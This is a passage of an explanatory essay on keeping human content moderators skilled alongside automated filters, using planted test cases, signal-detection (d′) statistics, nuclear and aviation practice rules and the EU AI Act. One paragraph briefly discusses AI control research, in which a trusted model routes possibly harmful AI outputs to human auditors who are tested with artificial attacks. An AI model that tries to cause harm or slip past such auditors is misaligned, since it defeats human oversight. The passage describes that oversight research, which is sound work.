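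Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, so it could have missed a modest difference. Planted cases did about as well as a second reader, but for the same number of images, each person saw eleven times as many targets when cases were planted. If the targets were extreme content, having two people read each item would be much easier on reviewers.

The other experiments planted targets at similarly high rates. Wolfe's bursts contained 200 planted targets for every 1,000 ordinary bags, and Becker's first experiment had 50 for every 250 ordinary displays. For a moderator with 400 items a day, either rate would mean 80 planted extreme items. These experiments therefore can't show whether one or two a day would improve anyone's judgement.

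Airports plant cases at a more realistic rate. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that introduced projection compared with those that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. Results have been less encouraging for security cameras, where long stretches of ordinary activity resemble a moderator's long videos. *CCTV* reports an experiment in which 73 people watched 90 minutes of video from an industrial plant, and some of them saw inserted objects meant to keep them alert. The objects did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

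### Testing reviewers with and without the filter

Planted cases can show whether reviewers' skill is declining, even if they don't improve it. Gan and Gan propose testing people on new cases whose answers independent experts have settled, once with the automated checker's help and once without. The test counts false alarms as well as misses, because someone who flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A moderation company could show its reviewers the filter's score on half the cases and hide it on the rest.

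Suppose reviewers have a d′ of 1.65 alone and 2.99 with the filter's score. The squares are about 2.7 and 8.9, so the filter adds about 6.2. If the filter has a d′ of 2.5 when scored alone on the same cases, its square is 6.25, which is about the same as that gain, and reviewers are using all the information in its score. If reviewers reach a d′ of only 2.6 with the filter's score, the square rises by only about 4. They may be deferring to the filter or ignoring it, or their judgments and its score may be based on the same clues.

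Gan and Gan also recommend retesting the filter itself on cases from current work. If its d′ fell, the company would have warning of a silent failure and could start retraining reviewers before a scandal revealed the problem.

The test's precision depends on how many cases it contains. With n violating cases and m clean ones, the standard error of d′ is approximately

√{H(1 − H) / [n × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [m × φ(z(F))²]}

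Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Gan and Gan consider people who catch 50% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of clean cases. With 100 violations and 100 clean cases, the standard error is about 0.25.

That is too imprecise to detect a modest decline in one reviewer. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35, so d′ would have to fall by about 0.7 before the company could be reasonably sure that the change wasn't chance. At the same false-alarm rate, a fall that large would cut this reviewer's detection from 50% to about 24%. For the test to catch a decline four times out of five, detection would have to fall to about 16%. The 15% loss of trained skill per period in Gan and Gan's simulation would lower d′ by only about 0.12, which would reduce detection to about 45%.

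Testing a whole team is more useful. If 25 reviewers each took such a test on different cases, the company could at best detect a fall of about 0.14 in their average d′, or about six percentage points in their detection rate. The two rounds would have to be equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee when abusers keep changing their methods.

Adding clean cases improves the test without exposing anyone to more extreme content. With 400 clean cases instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16. By the formula, 50 extreme items and 400 clean ones would give about 0.21, still lower than with 100 of each. Even 25 extreme items would give about 0.27, though so few might not cover all the kinds of abuse that the company cares about.

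A test with many violations can't fully predict what reviewers do when violations are rare. Peltier and Becker found a correlation of 0.67 between people's search scores when half the displays contained a target and when a tenth did, so one score accounted for less than half of the variation in the other. A company could measure d′ with a separate test and plant a few cases in the ordinary queue to see whether reviewers have become too reluctant to flag violations.

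Gan and Gan suggest similar tests for people who audit AI systems. In research on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm, a weaker, trusted model often chooses which outputs people check. Researchers may assume that people always recognise an attack when they see one. They already create artificial attacks to test these systems, and could use the same attacks to test the auditors. To catch 99% of attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of clean work, auditors would need a d′ of about 4. Practice alone may never get them to that level, so a company might also need to add a second monitor or delay risky work.

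### How much practice do other professions require?

Some regulators require regular practice as well as testing. Gan and Gan describe two American rules, as they stood in September 2026:

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days, in that type of aircraft |
| Testing or rare events | Annual operating test and annual practice of specified abnormal events | Not covered by this rule |

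A reactor operator must work a minimum of 56 to 60 hours a quarter, or about 11% of full-time work. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. Most shifts are presumably uneventful, so the annual exercises probably prepare operators better for an emergency.

The pilots' rule ensures recent experience with takeoffs and landings, but it doesn't test mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

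Gan and Gan suggest combining a minimum amount of unaided work with regular tests and supervised practice for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to detect, not on a number of hours.

A moderation company could copy the reactor rule by having each reviewer spend seven days a quarter confirming everything the filter flags. In the example, a reviewer would see about 84 extreme items on those days and 58 on the other 58 working days, for a total of 142. They would see 65 without this practice and 780 if they confirmed everything all quarter. Nobody has tested whether seven days would be enough to maintain a moderator's skill.

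European law on AI is less specific. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and are aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to check that they do.

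The original law set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for many of them. Content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these articles probably wouldn't cover a platform's filter. The Digital Services Act does cover platforms and requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints. A company could formally meet that requirement while its staff got worse at judging extreme content.

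### Planting extreme content

Planted cases become less useful as reviewers learn to recognize them. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two collections of about 1,000 images, showing each weapon from four angles. An average screener would have seen each weapon once or twice a year, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images annually. A moderator, however, might remember a distinctive video after seeing it once.

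People can also tell that a case is planted even when they have never seen it before. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. About 34% looked unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through another object or was in an implausible hiding place. This was true of 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. Screeners who learn to look for such signs could score well on planted images without getting better at finding real weapons.

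Reviewers might easily spot a planted post if its account had no history or nobody had replied to it. A company could avoid this by planting real posts from its own records with their original context. It would also have to make sure a planted threat never triggered a real report to the police.

Using real child sexual abuse material to train or test reviewers may be illegal. Exceptions to possession laws let companies report the material and preserve evidence, but don't necessarily let them keep a training library. Each use of a real image would also let another person see the victim. Synthetic images would often be illegal too.

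Invented grooming messages or threats avoid most of these problems because they are only text and involve no real victim. But, like artificial tests of AI monitors, they can include only tricks their writers already know, so a reviewer could pass every test and still miss new code words. Staged violence may lack the small details that help reviewers tell a real killing from a film scene.

Some training may not require extreme content. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of harmless object and then searched simulated bags for threats. They could search effectively by ruling out what they knew to be safe. Moderators could perhaps learn similarly from film effects, medical photographs and other harmless content that filters often misclassify as abuse. This would probably help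 them recognise mistaken removals, but it couldn't teach them what a new code word means.

For skills that do require practice with extreme content, a company could start with items that people have to view anyway. The earlier audit of removals under the rules on extreme content contained 210 items. If two of 25 reviewers independently judged each item, each reviewer would judge about 17. An experienced specialist could settle disagreements and explain the answers, which would give reviewers feedback without a library of planted cases.
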